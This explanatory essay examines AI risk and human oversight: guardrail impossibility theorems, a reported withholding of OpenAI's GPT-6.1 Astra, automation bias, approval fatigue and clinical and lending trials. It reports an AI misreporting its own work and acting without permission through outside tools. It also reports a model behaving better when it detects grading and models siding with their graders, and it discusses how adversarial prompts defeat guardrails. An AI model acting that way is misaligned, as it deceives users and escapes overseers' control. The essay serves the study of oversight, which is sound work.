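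In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October, because of how it behaved in the company's own tests (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, *Wall Street Journal*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Both faults matter more because the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help.

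These reports do not include failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the regression was. The harm an overeager model does also depends on which tools its users connect to it. A customer could have kept it away from anything dangerous, but OpenAI could not make every customer do so. A fault in a widely sold model can appear in thousands of offices at once, much as a shared cause can disable two safeguards together. Shelving a model also does not take it out of use entirely. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

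### A proof about guardrails

Developers also surround their models with guardrails, which are rules and filters meant to block forbidden requests. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proves a limit on what guardrails can do. The proof adapts a result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

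Suppose that a policy divides all prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones. A checker C is a program that receives a statement T about the forbidden prompts, together with a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if p proves T. Vassilev's theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T such that

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

The theorem assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. It also assumes infinitely many forbidden prompts. Vassilev justifies this by noting that anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless words.

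The proof uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's result, which is about the length of computer programs. There are only finitely many programs up to any given length, say, a billion bits. Each prints at most one prompt, so together they cannot print all the forbidden prompts. So for some forbidden prompt x, every program that prints x is longer than a billion bits.

If the checker could confirm a statement of this kind, someone could write a program that tries every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until the checker confirms one, then prints the prompt that the statement is about. The program needs about 30 bits to store the number one billion, plus fixed instructions that might run to a few million bits. If the instructions are longer, the same argument works with a larger number. This short program would print a prompt that no short program can print, which is a contradiction.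 The checker can therefore never confirm any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true.

Vassilev infers that some adversarial prompt will get past any policy. In the words of a NIST announcement from June 2026, no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". This inference requires a step beyond the theorem, whose unprovable statements are about how long a program must be to print a prompt, not whether a filter would block it. The conclusion also cannot hold for every system, since a chatbot whose only rule is to refuse every request is useless but cannot be talked into anything. The problem arises for systems that have to answer legitimate requests, because their filters must separate good prompts from bad ones in ordinary, ambiguous language. The practical conclusion does not depend on the theorem alone, because Vassilev also cites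 tests from 2025 in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

Real systems also limit the length of a prompt, so the number of forbidden prompts is finite and a complete list of them exists in principle. In practice, nobody could write that list or test every entry. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this case and remarks that the Earth lacks the resources to test every prompt within the limit.

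Even on the broadest reading, the proof shows only that a failure exists. By this standard, a guardrail that fails once in 20 attacks and one that fails once in ten billion are equally imperfect, though a regulator would treat them very differently. The proof doesn't measure how hard the failure is to find or how much damage would follow, and it provides no method of attack. Vassilev advises defenders to keep searching for weaknesses, update the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly, with the aim of making an attack take more resources than attackers have.

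That aim is harder to meet when many companies use similar systems. If finding a new exploit costs $500,000 and using it on one company earns $50,000, an attacker with one target would lose money, but an attacker who can reuse the exploit would profit after the tenth company. NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that a weakness found in one company's system soon leads to attacks on others that share it.

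The theorem suggests that no developer can make a model safe against every misuse. This does not clearly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because the limit also applies to rules outside the model. Vassilev's definition of a guardrail includes filters in the surrounding software and infrastructure. The theorem does not rule out a different kind of measure, which is to restrict what the system can do after a guardrail fails.

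### What a gatekeeper can still verify

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) presents a related theorem about AI systems that write programs. A gatekeeper reads each program and decides whether it may run. One rule is that the program must never perform a certain forbidden action. Pérez-Acle proves that no finite rulebook, backed by evidence that a machine can check, can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. Watching programs run will eventually catch any that break the rule, but a program that has behaved well so far may still break it at the next step.

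The difficulty goes back to the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. For example, a program could search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, is true, so a gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program.

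Unlike Vassilev, Pérez-Acle also measured how often the problem arises. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught every program known to be unsafe. The problem arose with programs written to defeat their own checker. But random programs are a poor guide to what an AI system would write, particularly one inclined to please or evade its checker.

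The theorem assumes programs that can express any computation and run without a time limit, so it may not apply to restricted systems. If every program must stop after a fixed time, a gatekeeper can decide every case, although in the worst case an always-correct gatekeeper needs about as long as running the program would take. A gatekeeper can also approve only programs of a kind it knows how to verify. The Linux operating system does this with small add-on programs called eBPF programs, admitting those it can prove safe and rejecting the rest.

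A checkable rule for safety also rejects some safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's small test models, the simplest such rule let through 72% of the permitted cases at the smallest size and 47% at the largest, though it never let through a forbidden one. A government can therefore sometimes demand proof if it accepts a less flexible system. The imaginary welfare agency could build its payment software so that no payment stops without a caseworker's signature. An engineer could verify that rule completely, but the proof would not show that the caseworker was right to sign.

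### Change one, then the other

A practical way to divide the risk between a model and its use is to change them one at a time. An evaluator first changes the model, keeps the deployment fixed and measures how much harm disappears. The evaluator then restores the original model, changes the deployment and measures again.

In the welfare office, the rushed version of the scheme produced 120 lasting wrongful refusals per 10,000 claims. The agency could buy a model that flags 150 honest claims where the old one flags 300, or it could restore the half hour per file and the written reasons. If caseworkers treat each flag from the new model just as they did before, the expected numbers of wrongful refusals are:

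| | Ten minutes per file, no reasons | Half an hour per file, written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 120 | 15 |
| New model | 60 | 7.5 |

Changing only the model prevents 60 of the 120 refusals (50%), and changing only the deployment prevents 105 (87.5%). The shares add up to 137.5% because either change alone would prevent many of the same refusals, since a lasting wrongful refusal requires a bad flag, a caseworker who confirms it and an appeal that fails. Making both changes prevents 112.5, so 60 + 105 − 112.5 = 52.5 refusals count towards both shares.

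The shares can also add up to less than 100%. Suppose the agency still runs an old fraud check that stops payments to exactly the same honest claimants as the model does. Removing either one alone would help nobody, so each would have a share of zero, even though removing both would prevent all of these refusals.

A court dividing compensation may need shares that add up to the total. It could average each change's effect over the two possible orders of making the changes, which here gives the model 30% of the 112.5 prevented refusals and the deployment 70%. This split is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show where the risk really was, because the model's effect depends on the office around it. The new model prevents 60 refusals in the rushed office and only 7.5 in the careful one. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that nobody can say how dangerous this model is without naming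 a deployment, but the model's contribution is well defined once a deployment is named.

The result also depends on which replacement is used for comparison. Either a perfect model or perfect caseworkers would prevent all 120 refusals, so comparing each with perfection would make both 100% responsible. The useful comparison is with something the agency could buy or do. Restoring the half hour takes about 167 more staff hours a month, or roughly an hour and a half for each wrongful refusal prevented, which the agency can compare with the price of the new model.

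People may also change their behaviour when the model changes. If caseworkers came to trust the new model's flags more, as in the earlier example, the rushed office would still produce 96 wrongful refusals, and the new model's share would fall from 50% to 20%. An engineer comparing two models might want the 50% figure, which keeps the caseworkers' habits fixed. The agency needs the 20% figure because it accounts for how caseworkers would respond to the new model.

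The published evidence on real models mostly covers the first half of the test, which changes the model. Højmark et al. kept the task the same and compared stages of training, and OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor. To cover the second half, which changes how the model is used, someone would have to run GPT-6.1 Astra with fewer permissions and measure how much of the danger remained. For phishing, changing one model may achieve little if attackers can use another, while a better email filter would work whichever model they used.

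The test can also help a government decide whom to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the legal principle of the "least cost avoider", which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Only the welfare agency can give its caseworkers more time, while only the developer can retrain the model for every agency that uses it, including those that never run a test of their own. Both may have duties for the same refusal, since either change may prevent it.

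An agency can compare two models by counting wrongful refusals because there are many of them. Disasters are too rare to compare this way, so the agency has to rely on near misses and simulated failures. Its trial also has to resemble ordinary work, because a model that behaves better when it detects signs of grading would make the new system look safer than it is. For the same reason, the agency should keep counting wrongful refusals after the trial ends.

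## How can human oversight add risk as well as remove it?

So far, the only kind of mistake the caseworkers in the imaginary welfare office have made is letting some of the model's bad flags through. Reviewers can also overrule a model when it is right, and their presence can persuade managers to use a system they would otherwise have rejected. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, an oversight framework that draws on computing, psychology and law, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that oversight can itself introduce errors and bias.

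### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account comes from industrial control rooms. Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. This leaves operators with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automatic system requires practice. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. The skill fades with disuse, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic plant may handle it like a novice. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual. And she needs to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel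 for this, but someone responding to a sudden alarm can't. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on people who had learned by running plants manually, and that their successors would lack this knowledge.

Watching is also hard, and experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. A more serious problem is that a company often installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator. The operator then cannot check each decision and can judge only whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) describes the same irony in AI for medical diagnosis,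 where doctors may oversee a system that was supposed to make up for their own imperfections. It also cites cases in which operators caught a machine's errors.

Bainbridge would keep people in the control room and maintain their skills by letting them run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. She warns that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training. She also notes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Caseworkers' skills can fade in the same way as reactor operators', but caseworkers are in a better position because they usually have time to think about a file.

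### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it seems reliable. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency appeared when operators had several tasks competing for their attention. Automation bias made people miss problems the machine had not flagged and act on its bad advice. Both experts and novices showed these tendencies. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The bias persists. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong.

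Checking reliable work less often can be a sensible use of attention. A clerk with ten tasks who stops checking the one that is right 99 times in 100 has more time for the other nine. But errors become harder to catch as they become rarer. Human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so checking a more accurate system can take more effort, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI in fields where mistakes have severe consequences.

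The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as an AI system becomes more reliable, as summarised in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency pays a reviewer a bonus for every file that ends up right. Reading a file carefully catches every error but takes effort that she values at $1. If the model is wrong on 2% of files, careful reading raises her chance of the bonus by two percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $50 to be worth the effort. If the model is wrong on 0.2% of files, the bonus must be at least $500, and a reviewer who reads nothing still collects it on 99.8% of files.

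A firm may therefore prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff engaged. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a formal model with a similar trade-off between AI quality and human effort. But inattention doesn't necessarily cancel all the benefit of a better system. In the welfare office, wrongful refusals still fell from 120 to 96 when caseworkers came to trust the improved flags.

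### Approving what an agent does

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or sending messages, with little direction from their users, though many ask for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users must then both get the work done and police the agent. To judge one request properly, users may need to understand the agent's plan, its earlier steps and the tools it has chosen, and the agent produces all of this faster than they can read it. After enough requests, they stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for a broader loss of scrutiny when agents outpace their reviewers, and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure.

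Overseeing AI can make people worse at it, which Mitchell and her co-authors summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". People cope with the work by taking shortcuts. Experienced software developers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests. They also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to evaluate and train their systems. A tired user approves summaries that are confident and easy to skim, and training on those approvals produces more of them, which makes the next user even less careful. This can happen without anyone intending it. Højmark and colleagues found that training can make a model side increasingly with its grader, which in this loop is a tired user. The loop is still a hypothesis, and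 some of the evidence on fatigue is self-reported.

Mitchell and colleagues sort their proposed remedies into six groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own decision before they see the agent's; the agent waits for explicit verification before a consequential step |
| Decision design | The agent acts alone within set limits; users review related actions in one batch |
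| Behavioural monitoring | Managers plant known errors, or check whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same |
| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI, and practise spotting fluent but wrong output |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts |
| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise, do not benefit from approving, and have no output targets |

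Several of these measures have drawbacks. Early evidence suggests that users dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI, and behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Planted errors give reviewers something to find, but Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Parasuraman and Manzey's findings suggest that training is weak on its own. Breaks, audits and separate roles are more promising because they do not rely on a tired reviewer's judgement. Asking for fewer approvals also directly addresses a cause of the fatigue.

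One objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and her co-authors partly agree, but tools can also mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new interface for reviewing agents. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Another objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Adaptation might not help, since a user can adapt to constant requests by clicking "yes" faster. A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require.

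### A signature that lets a worse system in

Suppose an office's staff make 150 mistakes in 10,000 decisions without AI. An AI model would cost less but make 500, so the managers would not let it decide alone. They agree to use it because a person will approve every decision, and they expect reviewers to catch 80% of the errors, leaving 100. But the reviewers catch only 40%, leaving 300. The office now makes twice as many mistakes as before, even though the reviewers removed 200 of the model's errors.

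Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. In the example, this illusion causes harm through the managers' decision to launch. Whether it adds risk depends on what the managers would have done without the reviewers. If they would have used the model anyway, having reviewers is a clear improvement. A realistic trial would have revealed the 40% figure before the launch.

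Volume can mislead managers in a similar way. *Flow-by-Flow* gives an example in which AI triples the number of applications to a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. If the agency used to approve 20 harmful products among 1,000 applications, it now approves 30 among 3,000. The public faces more harmful products even though each decision is safer. Whether the public is worse off overall depends on how much good the other new products do, which the error rate does not measure.

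### The nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that human operators can protect a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for failures they had limited power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots to fly manually. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, which had them monitoring the controls more than using them. One pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Its angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning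 resumed. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

The French investigators also cited training and the feedback the pilots received from the aircraft, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not on this aircraft. Certification rules also shift blame toward pilots, because an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the handover then goes wrong, it is officially the pilot's failure alone.

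This is unfair to operators and can also leave the hazard in place. An airline that blames a pilot can replace the pilot and keep the same cockpit. An agency that expects a caseworker to take the blame has less reason to give her another twenty minutes per file. These effects on safety are plausible, but Elish did not set out to show them. Her study was about public perceptions of a few well-known accidents.

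The pilots did make serious mistakes, and operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Patients sued the manufacturer, and a headline blamed a computer mistake. Elish suggests that the technicians were not blamed because they could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and because inquiries had already assigned fault before the press reported the accidents.

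### When does a reviewer help?

A short formula covers the errors that review removes and those it adds. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

The first term is the AI's uncorrected errors and the second is the reviewer's new ones. Review reduces the total only if it corrects more than it spoils, that is, if

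e·d > (1 − e)·f.

For 10,000 decisions and a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors, the results are:

| AI's error rate (e) | Correct outputs spoiled (f) | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 200 | 100 | 294 | 394 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 200 | 100 | 49 | 149 |
| 10% | 3% | 1,000 | 500 | 270 | 770 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in the first and last rows, but she nearly doubles the accurate AI's errors and removes almost a quarter of the poor AI's errors. The accurate AI makes few errors for her to correct and produces many correct outputs that she can wrongly change. She adds more errors than she removes when the AI's error rate is below f/(f + d), or about 5.7%.

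The more careful reviewer in the middle row, who spoils 0.5% of the AI's correct outputs, also adds more errors than she removes once the AI's error rate falls below about 0.5%, even if she catches every error the AI makes. In the welfare office, by contrast, 300 of the 500 flags are wrong, so a rushed caseworker who cleared half of the wrong flags would reduce the total number of errors even if she also cleared half of the 200 genuine frauds.

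Telling reviewers to be more suspicious may not help. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse oversight using signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. A more suspicious observer catches more real signals but also raises more false alarms. In the simplest version of the theory, the reviewer in the first row could raise d from 50% to 70% only by letting f rise from 3% to about 8.75%, which would leave about 920 errors. If she overruled the AI less often, and d fell to 20% and f to about 0.3%, about 190 errors would remain. To improve d without worsening f, she needs better information, more time or more skill.

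The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the AI reads medical scans and misses 200 tumours, and the reviewer catches 100 of them but orders 294 needless follow-up scans. If a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a needless scan, the harm falls from 2,000 units to 1,294, although the number of errors nearly doubles. Review reduces harm in this example as long as a missed tumour is more than 2.94 times as bad as a needless scan. Review can also increase harm while reducing the number of errors. With the AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer corrects 500 errors and adds 270, but if each added error does twice as much harm as a corrected one, total harm rises.

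### What an error count leaves out

Defenders of human oversight can reply that accuracy was never its only purpose. A claimant about to lose her income may want a person to hear her reasons and be able to act on them, which is a matter of dignity. Legitimacy matters too, and Bainbridge thought the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Despite her argument about crumple zones, Elish considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks. Someone has to make those judgements before the formula can be used, because it depends on which outputs count as correct.

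These are good reasons to give someone time and authority, but they do not justify a reviewer who approves everything. Her d and f are both zero, so she leaves the number of errors unchanged, and she gives the claimant no real hearing. When review adds errors, they count against its other benefits. In the first row of the table, review adds 194 wrong decisions, and the people who receive them also have a claim to dignity.

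An appeals process can sometimes give people a hearing while leaving fewer errors than a review of every decision. Suppose the AI makes 200 wrong decisions in 10,000, and 400 people appeal, including 150 of those it has wronged. The reviewer from the first row now sees only these 400 cases. She corrects 75 errors and wrongly reverses about 8 correct decisions, leaving about 133 errors, compared with 394 when she reviews everything. She does better because more than a third of the cases she sees were wrongly decided, rather than one in 50. But the other 50 people the AI has wronged get no hearing, and they may include those least able to appeal.

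## How well do people oversee AI in experiments and trials?

Only measurement can show how many of an AI's mistakes a reviewer corrects and how many of its correct outputs she wrongly overrides. Researchers have now tested doctors, recruiters and bankers, and the results seem to conflict because the researchers set different tasks. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding jobs. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, she spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, she and the AI outperform either alone. The most discouraging experiments tested error detection. The most encouraging trial compared people with and without AI, which is an easier test to pass.

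### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised study of whether physicians notice when a diagnostic AI stops working. Neely (2026) reports its main results in a commentary, *A human in the loop is not a control*. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%, then to 50%, and finally to zero in the last block, where they also mismatched the audio and visual cues.

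The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said so.

The physicians' 58% accuracy in the last block is better than it looks, because the AI was wrong every time and they had to reject its advice to answer correctly. Yet most of them did not report that the AI had deteriorated. Correcting an output and recognising a broken system seem to be separate skills, and a hospital that relies on its doctors to report a failing AI needs them to have the second skill.

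In the first block, physicians working with an AI that was right 90% of the time were 81% accurate, so the AI would have done better alone. Suppose a hospital's AI is always either working as in the first block or broken as in the last. Physicians lower accuracy by 9 percentage points when it works and raise it by 58 when it is broken, so they improve average accuracy only if the AI is broken more than 9/67 of the time, or about 13%. Few hospitals would keep an AI that failed that often, although many would accept somewhat lower average accuracy to avoid a day on which every diagnosis is wrong.

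One group of physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. It did not improve their performance. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study had only 48 physicians, so the gap may be partly due to chance, but it does not support the idea that forming a judgement first protects people.

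Simple arithmetic suggests why it might not. Suppose a physician chooses between two diagnoses and is right 70% of the time on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She can compare her answers with the AI's, but nobody tells her which are correct.

| AI's accuracy | Cases out of 20 in which she agrees with it | AI errors she would see if someone gave her the right answers |
|---|---|---|
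| 90% | 13 | 2 |
| 60% | 11 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 0% | 6 | 20 |

When the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, its errors quadruple, but the physician disagrees with it only about two more times in 20 cases, which she could easily attribute to a run of hard patients. If she is right only half the time on her own, she agrees with the AI in about 10 cases out of 20 however accurate it is, so forming her own view first doesn't help her judge it. The mismatched cues in the last block may have worsened physicians' own judgements, bringing their accuracy closer to 50%.

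This is only part of the explanation, because the hypothetical physician would disagree with a completely broken AI in 14 of 20 cases and should notice the problem. The real physicians may have blamed themselves for the disagreements, or listened again and heard what the AI's answer had led them to expect.

A hospital that pooled 10,000 such cases would almost certainly notice agreement falling from 6,600 cases to 5,400. Neely reports that the researchers favour monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to correcting single outputs in real time.

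The study covered one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do. The researchers call it initial evidence, but the result fits much older work. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33 to 48% of cases. In the last block of the heart-sound study, physicians gave the wrong answer in about 42% of cases. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but nothing here suggests that two decades of familiarity with computers have solved the problem.

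Explanations have not helped much either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the AI also explained its predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Practice with the system may not be enough. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports research in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

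### Recruiters, bankers and a biased adviser

Reviewers of diagnoses check whether advice is correct, but reviewers of hiring and lending decisions also have to notice when it is unfair. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether they do. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. This gave the study applicants with a known record. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used neither.

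Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third had no AI, a third had a fair AI and a third had a generic one. They earned money according to how well an applicant they had chosen had performed. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning seems to have made little difference, since these users followed the generic AI as readily as others followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals had tended to favour women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality.

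Gaudeul and colleagues call the professionals' behaviour algorithm aversion. The professionals were not deferring to the AI, as they would under automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and those who had it earned no more than those who did not. The professionals ignored most of the AI's useful advice, yet its bias still shifted their choices. Their own stated preferences for certain types of applicant also influenced them, about as much with either AI as without one.

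The payment scheme complicates the result. It rewarded picking strong performers, and the generic models had higher measured accuracy, at about 91 to 92% compared with 85% for the fair ones, so following discriminatory advice was more profitable. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish people who missed the bias from people who saw it and wanted the money. The sums were small, averaging about €6 for recruiters and €4.40 for bankers, but real employers offer similar incentives on a larger scale. In interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions turned out well and too little guidance on when to override.

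The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion for overseers whose pay depends on something other than preventing discrimination, but it did not test people whose job was to find discrimination.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

An overseer has to be able to do the task herself, and Bainbridge feared that automation would erode that ability. Researchers can check this in colonoscopy, where a doctor moves a camera through the bowel looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while an AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

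Four Polish centres introduced such an AI at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

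If AI caused the whole drop, about one patient in 17 left with an undetected adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. But other things changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which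 can strongly affect what they find. Detection rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck.

Even with the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% from before the centres had any AI, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Either the doctors had become less careful despite the AI's help, or something unrelated to AI was lowering detection for everyone. We cannot tell which from this study. The study also found no decline in detection of advanced adenomas or cancers (six cancers before and eight after), but those numbers are too small to be reassuring.

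*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in a Norwegian trial, covering the periods before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

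| Doctors | Before AI | AI on | AI off, during the same period | After the AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not studied |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | not studied | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | not studied | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the less experienced doctors, and neither they nor the more experienced doctors did significantly better or worse after it was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their habit of relying on it would be strongest, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they do not come from rival research groups.

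The Norwegian result is weaker evidence of safety than "no significant change" suggests. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. They also reached that phase about two years after starting, on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

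If the Polish effect is real, other trials may overstate how much AI helps doctors. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of this gap arose because doctors in the comparison groups had grown used to AI and performed worse without it. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking which trials used doctors who had already worked with AI.

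### Mammograms in Sweden

The best evidence in favour of people working with AI comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. In the AI group, the system first sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, then helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

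Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results on interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The figures for cancers found and for workload come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

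| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
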